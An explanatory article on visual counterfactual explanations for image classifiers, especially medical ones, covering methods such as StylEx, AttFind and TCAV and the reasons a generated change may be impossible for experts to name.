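# Unfamiliar concepts in counterfactual explanations: interpreting them by hand and extracting and labelling them automatically

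## Counterfactual explanations and the problem of naming what they show

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to decide differently. For an image classifier, the explanation is a version of the original image altered just enough to change the decision. Sometimes people can see the alteration clearly but do not know what it is. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Google, trained classifiers on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outer eye. They then made animations in which one feature of an image grows stronger or weaker and the classifier's output changes with it. Clinicians recognised many of these changes. In other cases, the change was "visible and detectable" in the animation,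 but the experts were "unable to clearly describe or rationalize" it. The team mention these cases among the limitations of their method and give no count of them.

A change without a name might be an unrecorded sign of disease, a quirk of how one clinic takes its images, or an artifact of the software that generated the image. Someone who cannot describe the change will have trouble finding out which of these it is, because they have no term to search for in the literature and cannot tell a colleague what to look for.

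### Definition and objective

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, an applicant who earned £30,000 a year was refused a loan and would have received it with an income of £45,000. In general, such an explanation states that a system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the outcome differs.

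A counterfactual explanation describes only what the system's output depends on. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about a person's beliefs. Someone who trusts an acquaintance for being a Capricorn would trust them less if they had been born under another sign, but that doesn't show that Capricorns are more trustworthy. Likewise, a counterfactual can accurately describe how a medical classifier behaves and still be misleading about the disease.

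To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* the candidate counterfactual, *f_w* the classifier with its learned weights *w*, *y′* the output wanted instead, and *d* a measure of the distance between two inputs. The squared term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, *d* is a penalty for moving away from the original, and λ sets their relative weight. The search keeps *w* fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts *w* until the outputs fit the data. In practice one solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

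The explanation depends heavily on the choice of *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and looked for the change that would bring one student's slightly above-average prediction down to the average. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual lowered the grade-point average from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score only from 39 to 38.4. When they rescaled the variables to allow for their different spreads, the nearest counterfactual for the same student and network lowered the exam score to 34 and the grade-point average only to 3.0. Both answers are true of the network, and which one the reader sees depends on a choice of distance that has nothing to do with the network.

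For these two answers, the researchers restricted race to 0 and 1, the only values it has in the data. In an unrestricted run, the search had set race to 0.3, a value that corresponds to no real person.

### Why images need a generative model

With images this last trouble becomes much worse. A search that is free to alter every pixel can flip the decision through changes too faint for a person to notice; researchers call the result an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues suggested, informally, that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that a counterfactual has to come from a *possible* world at least as much as from a close one. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the version of the objective that has this requirement built in:

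$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\ d(x,\tilde{x})\quad \text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde{x})<0\ \ \text{and}\ \ \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

The counterfactual is now written *x̃*. The classifier gave the original a positive score, so a score below zero means the decision has flipped. The new symbol, *M*, stands for the data manifold, which is roughly the set of images that could pass for real ones of the kind in question.

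Nobody can write a formula for the set of all realistic chest X-rays, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, a network trained on many examples to produce new images of the same kind. A common design is the generative adversarial network (GAN). *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes its training as a contest in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so that each network improves against the other.

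In its basic form, the generator turns a code, a list of numbers, into an image. The space of all codes is the latent space. Neighbouring codes tend to give similar images, and in a well-organised latent space, moving in certain directions changes mostly one property, such as the width of the blood vessels in a retina. The search for a counterfactual can therefore adjust the code instead of the pixels, and the generator's output will usually look like a real image. However, a large enough step through latent space can still give an unrealistic image, as Lang and colleagues warn.

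Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, serve the same purpose. So does *CounterFlow* (2026), which uses flow matching, a newer technique that trains a network to move samples smoothly from one distribution to another. Its tests so far are on two standard collections of small images, MNIST for digits and CIFAR-10 for everyday objects.

A generator alone does not explain a classifier. Mertes and colleagues point out that a network trained only to turn images of healthy lungs into images of diseased ones shows how the two groups differ, but the classifier may use only some of those differences. They therefore include the classifier's decision in the generator's training objective. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) instead leave out the classifier and swap only the factors that distinguish one group from the other, because they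 argue that counterfactuals driven by a classifier inherit its biases and its reliance on shortcuts. This choice is reasonable for studying a disease, but anyone who wants to know what a particular model has learned needs to see those biases and shortcuts.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model responds to. Bender and colleagues think that work on image counterfactuals has focused too much on image quality and too little on faithfulness. They value a poor image that correctly shows the features in use over a good-looking one that does not. Generative models make faithfulness harder to judge because they put a second network between the classifier and the reader. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a visible change reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's own assumptions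 about images, or a by-product of the search. A change that comes from the generator rather than from what the classifier uses is an artefact. The same paper proposes a method without a generator, though most existing methods rely on one.

### Where, what and why

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks each pixel according to its influence on the decision. Mertes and colleagues worked with a classifier for pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a clouding of the lung. A heatmap can mark the lung without showing what about it influenced the decision.

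Even the location of the feature a network relies on can be hard to read from a saliency map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom, and arranged the training so that some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. They showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked which one a network used. According to Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, 52 per cent answered correctly, about the same as chance.

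A counterfactual pair, meaning an original together with its counterfactual, shows *what* differs, such as a clear lung in one image and a cloudy lung in the other. It doesn't show *why* the difference helps to predict the answer. Lang and colleagues treat that as a separate step and give it to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. One of their classifiers gave a higher probability of low haemoglobin when the eyeliner in a photograph grew thicker. The panel suspected a confounder, a factor that accompanies the condition without being a sign of it, because makeup and low haemoglobin are both common among women of reproductive age. The panel could reason about the change because eyeliner is easy to name, but it would have had nowhere to start if nobody could say what had changed.

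### Concepts, labels and lists drawn up in advance

A concept here is a property that recurs across many inputs and that a model may use, whether or not people have a word for it. A label is a short text describing the concept. Labels can be unfaithful too. For example, "wider vessels" may be a fair description of what a person sees in a set of counterfactual pairs but still be wrong about the classifier, if the classifier responds to a slight darkening that accompanies the widening.

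Kim and colleagues describe interpreting a network as finding a function from one space to another. The first space, *E_m*, contains the network's internal state, and the second, *E_h*, contains the concepts people think with. They accept that such a function may fail to explain some aspects of *E_m*. An unnamed counterfactual seems to be an example of this failure, because the network's output depends on something for which people have no ready concept.

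Their own method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts from the human side. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network that recognises zebras makes use of stripes. She collects a set of pictures of striped things (some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images) and a set of random pictures. She feeds both to the network and records the activations, the internal values at some chosen layer *l*. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from the rest, and the vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each zebra photograph *x* she computes

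$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

where *f_l(x)* is the photograph's activations at layer *l* and *h* turns activations into the score for "zebra". *S(x)* is positive if a tiny push in the direction of stripes would raise that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. Since any random pile of pictures also yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

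TCAV is a good way to test a suspicion somebody already has. In the caption experiment, people who saw TCAV scores almost always identified the right network. But the method can only score the concepts it is given, so it misses any that nobody thought to include. TCAV needs pictures rather than words, so an analyst could in principle test a property she has no name for, but she would first have to know which pictures have it, which is most of what she was trying to find out. Later methods of the same family share the restriction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) measures how far a single decision, such as recognising a cow, depends on a concept such as grassland, and again a person has to choose the concept and supply the images.

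Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for detecting when a list of concepts is incomplete. Several concepts on a list may each be mildly related to a prediction while the main one remains undiscovered. The score measures how much of the model's accuracy above chance one can recover from the listed concepts alone, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. In their worked example, the output depends on whether an odd number of yes-or-no features are present. The full list of features scores 1, but leaving out any one of them lowers the score to 0, because the remaining features predict the output no better than a guess. A low score therefore indicates that the list has a gap, but not what is missing.

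Counterfactual generation searches the generator's latent space without needing a list of concepts, so it can find any change that the generator can draw and the classifier responds to, including one that no expert would have proposed. This is a large part of its appeal for research, and it is also why experts end up with animations they cannot describe.

Most of the evidence on how to handle this problem comes from image classifiers, especially medical ones. One reason is that, as Lang and colleagues note, their type of generator works well on standardised images such as X-rays and retinal photographs but can struggle when backgrounds, poses and distances vary. Some medical classifiers also detect patient characteristics that clinicians did not know the images contained, and in these cases existing terms probably do not cover everything the counterfactuals show.

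Researchers generate changes that a person can look at one at a time, then ask experts to describe them. If the experts can't describe a change, researchers can define a way to measure it or teach people to recognise it without a name. Automated methods group many counterfactuals into recurring concepts and use language models to label each concept. Researchers then need to test these labels against the classifier.

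## Why a counterfactual can show a change that nobody can name

A change that clinicians cannot name may be an unrecorded sign of disease, a flaw of the image generator, a familiar sign too faint to make out, or a mixture of several changes. These cases can look much alike on a screen, but they call for different responses. For example, there is little point in looking for a biological explanation if the change is a flaw of the generator.

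An unnamed change is one that nobody has a description for, and two other situations are easy to confuse with it. In the first, a word exists but the viewer doesn't know it. For example, an engineer may see only a pale ring around the iris where an ophthalmologist recognises corneal arcus. In the second, everyone can name the change but nobody knows at first why it matters, as with the eyeliner in the test for low haemoglobin.

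### Signals outside the experts' vocabulary

What a classifier learns depends on where its training labels come from. When radiologists label X-rays by eye, the classifier learns to reproduce judgements based on visible signs, most of which radiologists can name. When the labels come from a blood test, training favours any pattern in the image that correlates with the test result, including patterns no expert has noticed. The same is true when classifiers are trained with labels from depth scans to detect macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in flat photographs.

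Such a classifier might only combine familiar signs more accurately than people do, without having found a new one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Superhuman play could come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack.

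Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, and several groups of co-authors picture this last possibility with two partly overlapping circles, *M* for machine knowledge and *H* for human knowledge. The part of *M* outside *H*, written *M−H*, holds the knowledge that only machines have. Schut and colleagues place move 37 in *M−H*, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised both the commentators and Lee. An unnamed sign of disease would also belong in *M−H*.

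The picture of overlapping circles has gaps as an argument. The two spaces that Kim and colleagues described in the TCAV paper shared no members, so they could not overlap. Drawing an overlap requires a rule for deciding when a machine's concept and a person's concept are the same, and the picture doesn't include one.

The contents of the circles also vary. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. In the 2025 version, *H* is people's "vocabulary", which includes their concepts, their knowledge and the capabilities that follow. But a clinician may be able to tell two kinds of image apart without having words for the difference, and a definition that merges knowledge with vocabulary does not account for that case.

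Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say they take the difference between human and machine concepts "as a premise". They also expect that concepts which seem to be shared would differ on careful inspection. Taken literally, this would mean that humans and machines share no concepts.

### What has been measured

Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from human games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network, stacked the activations for each set into a matrix, and computed the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. They treat rank informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts. At layer 19, one of the late layers, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At the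 layer that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had almost equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the gap.

This is suggestive, but both matrices come from AlphaZero's network, so the test compares how AlphaZero represents two collections of games. It doesn't directly measure how a grandmaster represents a position. A grandmaster may also know ideas that never came up in the sampled games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives better evidence that human concepts and AlphaZero's overlap. It reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games.

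Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million answers from people who were shown three images of objects and asked to pick the odd one out. They simulated the same task for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, by pairing the two images with the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out. From each set of choices they derived a small number of dimensions, such as "round" or "food-related", that predict which image gets picked.

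The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70. Raters found the nature of five human dimensions (7.35 per cent) and six network dimensions (8.57 per cent) unclear. Overall, they found the network's dimensions harder to interpret but could make some sense of most of them.

However, the names often fitted badly. On a dimension that looked like "animal", the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Human and network similarities correlated at 0.55 across all pairs of images. The study may also overstate how easily a network's dimensions can be named. Its method favours sparse dimensions, which are easier to interpret, and VGG-16, unlike a classifier trained on blood tests, had learned from categories that people chose.

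These results support a weaker claim than the circles suggest. Many human and machine concepts match loosely, and nobody has yet mapped a separate region of concepts that only machines use. A clinician who struggles to name a change may therefore be looking at one that resembles a known sign but includes cases the sign would exclude. The five unclear human dimensions are a further reason for caution, since people evidently rely on some distinctions that are hard to name.

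Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the objection that ordinary language can describe anything, given enough words. But they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy for regular use, so they propose new words for machine concepts. On this view, "nobody can name it" usually means that nobody has a short name for it. Schut and colleagues add that even a long description has a problem, because its words belong to existing ideas and will make a new concept sound like an old one.

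Researchers can roughly test whether a classifier uses a signal that experts have no name for by applying the completeness score from Yeh and colleagues to all the named signs that experts can think of. A low score suggests that it does, but a high score is less conclusive, because a named sign can raise the score if it usually occurs with an unnamed sign that the classifier uses.

### Changes that are faint, fused or spread out

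A change may also go unnamed because it is hard to see. Counterfactual searches favour the smallest change that flips the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed people handwritten digits and simple doodles that a network had misclassified, and asked them to produce their own counterfactuals. The participants made larger changes than the algorithms did, and their edited images were closer to typical members of the other class. The paper also cites a survey in which only about 7 per cent of counterfactual methods had been specifically tested with users, so the developers of most methods don't know whether people can see the changes their methods produce.

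A faint change can be exaggerated by moving the image's code further in the same direction or by amplifying the difference between the two images. If an expert then recognises the change, it was hard to name because it was faint. But moving the code a long way may add changes that were absent from the original pair.

Other changes are easy to see but combine several things. If wide vessels and dark backgrounds tend to occur together in the training images, the generator may learn to alter both with a single adjustment. An expert looking for one sign then finds none that fits. Classifiers can combine properties too. Mahner and colleagues found a dimension in VGG-16 that mixed "green" with "organic", and such mixtures of visual and semantic properties made up a larger share of the network's dimensions than of people's.

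A clue to this kind of fusion is that experts disagree but are each partly right, with one mentioning the vessels and another the background. Altering each component separately can show which of them changes the classifier's output. It may be only one of them, or the output may change only when both are altered together.

A third difficulty is that some changes affect the whole image. Many clinical terms refer to something one can point at, such as a lesion or a blocked vessel, but one can't point at a slight loss of sharpness across a photograph or at the colour shifts that appear among concepts extracted from skin-lesion classifiers. A heatmap would mark the whole image, so asking where the change is doesn't help. Measurements over the full image, such as average brightness, colour balance and contrast, are more useful. It also makes sense to check which camera and clinic each image came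 from, since differences in equipment and lighting tend to affect the whole picture.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two are formally the same, since finding either means searching for the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. The input found this way may not explain anything. Learning that a higher income would have changed the decision explains a refused loan, but people can't make sense of a faint speckle that makes a network classify a building as a car.

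Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations, and Browne and Swift reject both. The first is that research on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that Su and colleagues made a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel in each, a visible change that still explains nothing. The second is that adversarial images do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that the world is full of manipulated images, and that some adversarial images are still misclassified after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

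Browne and Swift attribute the difference to semantics, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Income and age mean something to the person who receives the explanation, but the redness of one pixel does not. In a photograph, the factors relevant to people are "dispersed and discontinuous in pixel space", so a search over pixels won't find them. If researchers knew what the units inside a network stood for, they could state counterfactuals in those terms, for instance that the network would have output "car" if its hubcap unit had been more active. But few units have such a clear meaning. Browne and Swift mention one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, and another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

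The formal equivalence is sound for a search over pixels. Searching with a generative model changes the problem, because the search can only return images the model can generate. That rules out much of the speckle, though perhaps not all. But the numbers in a latent code have no more stated meaning than pixels do.

Browne and Swift also seem to tie meaning too closely to the input variables. No single pixel means "eyeliner", yet people recognise eyeliner at once in the altered photograph. An explanation can work if the viewer recognises something in the finished image, even if the individual variables have no meaning. An unnamed counterfactual is an awkward intermediate case because people can see the change, which they usually can't with an adversarial example, but the change has no ready meaning, whereas a change in income does.

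### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples, which researchers had long tended to regard as a defect of networks, reveal properties of the data. Images contain robust features, which people can perceive and which still indicate the right class after a small deliberate change to the image. They also contain non-robust features, which predict the class on ordinary images but can indicate the wrong one after a tiny change.

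"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on it. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network performed well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. This suggests that the imperceptible patterns carried real information about cats. A medical classifier might likewise be accurate because of patterns that no clinician could see.

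A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), complicates this account with a stricter test. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small toy models, they could control robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and control superposition by changing robustness. For ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition.

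*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the earlier theory. When a network is trained on deliberately disturbed images (adversarial training), it drops non-robust features and so has fewer features to pack in. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

The dispute affects what to do with an invisible or meaningless change. A change that reflects a regularity in the data may be worth measuring, whereas one caused by interference inside a network is mainly a fact about that network. Running the original and its counterfactual through a second, separately trained classifier gives some indication of which kind it is, though adversarial examples often fool more than one network. Retraining the classifier to be robust is another option, but the new counterfactuals would explain the retrained classifier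 rather than the one in use.

### Changes that come from the generator

Generators reproduce images imperfectly, so some differences between a counterfactual and the original photograph may be there only because the generator redrew the picture. It is fairer to compare the counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction of the original, made without trying to alter the decision. Any difference between the photograph and this reconstruction is an artefact. Other artefacts appear only in the counterfactual, when the generator adds something that usually accompanies the intended change. One can detect these by undoing the suspicious part and running the classifier again. If the output stays the same, that part did not contribute to the change in the decision.

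A subtler problem is that image-translation networks can store information about the original image in the counterfactual. Mertes and colleagues built GANterfactual on one such design, CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One generator, *F*, might turn diseased lungs into healthy ones, while another, *G*, does the reverse. To keep *F* from producing a healthy lung unrelated to the input, training penalises the difference between *G*(*F*(*x*)) and *x*, so that translating an image there and back restores the original. *G* can restore the disease in the right place only if the healthy image contains a record of where it was.

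Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed how a network can meet this demand when translating aerial photographs into street maps and back. A map omits most of what a photograph contains, yet the reconstructed photographs included details, such as structures on a roof, that were not visible in the map. The first generator had encoded these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that the second could decode. By adding a suitable pattern to a map, Chu and colleagues could make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice.

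The visible change in a counterfactual pair may therefore be only part of the change. Clinicians could describe a shadow on the lung while the classifier responds to a pattern they can't see. Training the generator to move the classifier's output, as GANterfactual does, might even encourage such patterns. Chu and colleagues did not study classifiers, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens. One check is to blur both images very slightly and run the classifier again. If the visible change remains but the output returns to its original value, hidden detail is a likely cause, though some real signs of disease are also tiny and would disappear with the blur.

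### Telling the causes apart

More than one cause can be present in the same pair of images, and a single pair is rarely enough to separate them. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks: reconstructing the original, amplifying the difference and blurring both images. A signal outside the experts' vocabulary is the hardest cause to establish, because failing to find a name is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger if the same difference appears in real photographs of people with and without the condition, because then it cannot be an artifact of the generator.

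| Cause | Visible sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Signal outside the experts' vocabulary | A clear change that recurs across many images, which experts can describe only vaguely or at length | Look for it in real images, then define a measurement or teach people to recognise it |
| Change too faint | The two images look the same, or differ only when shown in quick alternation | Exaggerate the change or amplify the difference |
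| Several changes fused | Experts give different descriptions, each of which fits part of the change | Alter each component alone and run the classifier |
| Change spread over the whole image | The overall impression differs, but nobody can point to a place | Measure brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness; compare cameras and clinics |
| Change added by the generator | The change also appears in a plain reconstruction, or undoing it leaves the classifier's output the same | Compare with the reconstruction; blur slightly to test for hidden detail |
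| Adversarial example | No visible change, or meaningless speckle, with a large jump in the output | Blur slightly and rerun; try a separately trained classifier |

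## Generating counterfactuals that change one attribute at a time

A counterfactual that changes several attributes at once is hard to describe, so researchers try to generate counterfactuals that change only one. An attribute is a factor of the generator, such as vessel width, that someone can raise or lower without changing the others. Whether researchers succeed depends largely on which generator they choose.

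Many generators can't change one attribute at a time. A translation network such as CycleGAN applies every difference it has learned in a single step. GANalyze, an older method, moves an image gradually from one class towards the other, but all the relevant attributes still change together, as *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) illustrates with lions and cheetahs. Lang and colleagues add that the most striking or familiar change can hide the others.

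### How StylEx ties a generator to a classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al.) introduced StylEx, the method that Lang and his co-authors later applied to medical images. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which generates an image through a stack of layers. Many numbers, the style values, control what each layer contributes, and the space of these values is called StyleSpace. Earlier research had found that a single StyleSpace coordinate often controls one recognisable property of the image.

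An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to draw plausible retinas without any input from the classifier, so it may leave out the small details on which a diagnosis depends. StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the training. An encoder *E* first compresses a photograph *x* into a code *w*. The classifier's output for the photograph, *C(x)*, is added to the end of the code, and a linear layer turns the combined list into style values. From these the generator draws an image *x′*, which should look like the original. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator together to reduce the sum

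$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss *L_adv* comes from the usual contest with a discriminator, and *L_reg* is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the latent space smooth. The reconstruction loss *L_rec* penalises differences between *x* and *x′*, measured pixel by pixel and with a score for perceived similarity. It also penalises differences between the codes that the encoder gives the two images. The classifier loss is

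$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\bigl[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr]$$

which measures how far the classifier's output on the redrawn image departs from its output on the original.

Suppose a deposit in a retinal image covers only a few pixels. Leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction loss, but if the classifier relies on it, the classifier's output changes and the classifier loss rises. Training therefore pushes the generator to draw it. Adding *C(x)* to the code also encourages StyleSpace to include attributes that affect the decision, because each style value can then depend directly on the classifier's output.

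### Searching for the attributes

After training, researchers look for the coordinates that affect the classifier's score. The 2021 paper's search algorithm, AttFind, starts with images that the classifier does not assign to some class, such as "dog". It increases one coordinate for one image, uses the generator to produce the altered image, and records the change in the classifier's score for "dog". It then does the same with the coordinate decreased, and repeats both steps for every other coordinate and image. The coordinate with the largest average rise in score becomes the first attribute. AttFind then sets aside the images on which this attribute had a large effect and searches the remaining ones for the next attribute. It stops when it has enough attributes or runs out of images.

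Lang and colleagues count affected images instead of averaging. Their generator has 5,952 coordinates. They discard the first 2,048, from the two earliest layers, because these tend to cause coarse, often unrealistic changes. In each of 1,000 images, 500 from each class, they move each of the other 3,904 coordinates up and down by four times its standard deviation, which produces about 7.8 million altered images per classifier. An attribute counts as affecting an image if the predicted probability changes by more than 0.15. To stay on the list, it must affect more than about 10 per cent of the images in both classes, or more than about 20 per cent in one. They adjusted these percentages by hand to leave roughly ten attributes per classifier, which is a convenient number to review, so the count does not estimate how many properties a classifier uses.

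If raising an attribute makes one class more likely, lowering it must also make the other class more likely. Lang and colleagues found this rule necessary to remove attributes that push an image outside the realistic range, where the classifier's output is unreliable.

An invented example with three attributes and four photographs illustrates the rules. A classifier gives each photograph a probability of an illness. Each cell shows how the probability changes when the attribute goes up and when it goes down.

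| Image and starting probability | Vessel width (up / down) | Background brightness (up / down) | Third coordinate (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, healthy, 0.20 | +0.30 / −0.05 | +0.04 / −0.03 | +0.35 / +0.30 |
| B, healthy, 0.35 | +0.25 / −0.10 | +0.06 / −0.05 | +0.25 / +0.20 |
| C, ill, 0.70 | +0.10 / −0.30 | +0.05 / −0.08 | +0.20 / +0.18 |
| D, ill, 0.85 | +0.05 / −0.20 | +0.02 / −0.06 | +0.10 / +0.12 |

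Vessel width stays on the list because it changes the probability by more than 0.15 in all four images, and wider vessels always raise it while narrower ones always lower it. Brightness is just as consistent, but its effect never reaches 0.15, so the search discards it. The search also discards the third coordinate, which changes the probability by more than 0.15 in three images but raises it whichever way the coordinate moves. Starting from the healthy images A and B, AttFind would also choose vessel width over the third coordinate. Raising the third coordinate adds 0.30 on average, compared with 0.275 for vessel width, but lowering it adds 0.25, and AttFind rejects coordinates that raise the score in both directions.

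This pattern most likely arises because both movements damage the image. But some measurements are normal in the middle of their range and indicate illness at both ends. A classifier that had learned such a measurement could produce the same pattern, and the search would then discard a real signal.

The search can find only what the classifier has learned, so Lang and colleagues set a minimum AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of the two classes. Four of their eight classifiers fall below the minimum: low haemoglobin (0.791) and high blood pressure (0.778) narrowly, and smoking (0.708) and poorly controlled blood sugar (0.702) by more. An attribute from a weak classifier still shows what changes that classifier's output, but it is a less promising lead on the disease.

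Most of these classifiers also predicted age or sex. After choosing attributes by their effect on the main prediction, the team measured how each one affected these extra predictions. The eyeliner attribute was linked to the predicted probabilities of both low haemoglobin and female sex, which supported the suspicion of a confounder.

AttFind is slow because it searches coordinates one by one. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, trained a version of StylEx on chest X-rays and used principal component analysis to combine its 3,040 coordinates into a few main directions. Searching the top eight took 5 minutes instead of 12 hours. It flipped 91 to 95 per cent of decisions, depending on the disease, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for AttFind.

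However, the combined directions were harder to separate into single changes. Radiologists listed the usual signs of three conditions and looked for them in ten healthy X-rays that the researchers had moved along the three strongest directions for each condition. Every direction added at least two of the listed signs, and one added five. A pacemaker appeared in one counterfactual for an enlarged heart. The radiologists could interpret these mixtures because they already knew each sign, but they might have overlooked an unnamed sign among the others.

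### Whether people can tell the attributes apart

*Explaining in Style* reports a two-part user study. In the first part, participants saw four short animations, each showing one attribute changing in one image. The two on the left showed the same attribute. One of the two on the right also showed that attribute, while the other showed a different one, and participants had to pick the match. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The study used the top six attributes for each classifier and compared StylEx with an earlier selection method by Wu and colleagues, which uses an ordinary StyleGAN2.

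A separate test on 1,000 images measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision. The researchers ran it on StylEx and on a version whose generator was trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, Wu and colleagues | Decisions flipped, StylEx | Decisions flipped, classifier left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
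| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91% | 91% | 58% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| Species of wild cat | not tested | not tested | 67% | 19% |
| Retina, macular oedema | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary generator did about as well on faces as one trained with the classifier, but it failed on retinas because all the images it generated were classified as "healthy". The researchers attribute the difference to the small, local features that separate the classes in retinas and leaves. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten attributes were rarely enough to flip the classification, but forty flipped it for 94 per cent of the images.

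The leaf results also show that people can recognise an attribute that has little effect on the classifier's decisions. Participants matched the attributes from Wu and colleagues' method about as well as those from StylEx, but changing Wu and colleagues' attributes flipped only 15 per cent of decisions.

In the second part of the study, other participants watched four animations of a single attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. The descriptions had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx attributes, compared with fewer than half of the attributes from the older method.

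These are good results, but the researchers ran the naming task only on faces, cats and dogs, which they chose because lay people know them well, so the results give little evidence of whether an ophthalmologist can name a change in a retina. The matching task is more relevant to unnamed changes because it requires no words. If experts can reliably match an attribute but describe it in different ways, they are probably seeing one coherent change that they have no term for.

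### Training several distinct changes at once

StylEx trains a generator first and looks for attributes afterwards. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the generator to produce a chosen number of distinct changes. Its examples include a melanoma classifier that relies on surgeons' pen marks as well as on the colour and shape of the lesion. A single counterfactual might show only a darker lesion, and a reader would then miss the reliance on pen marks.

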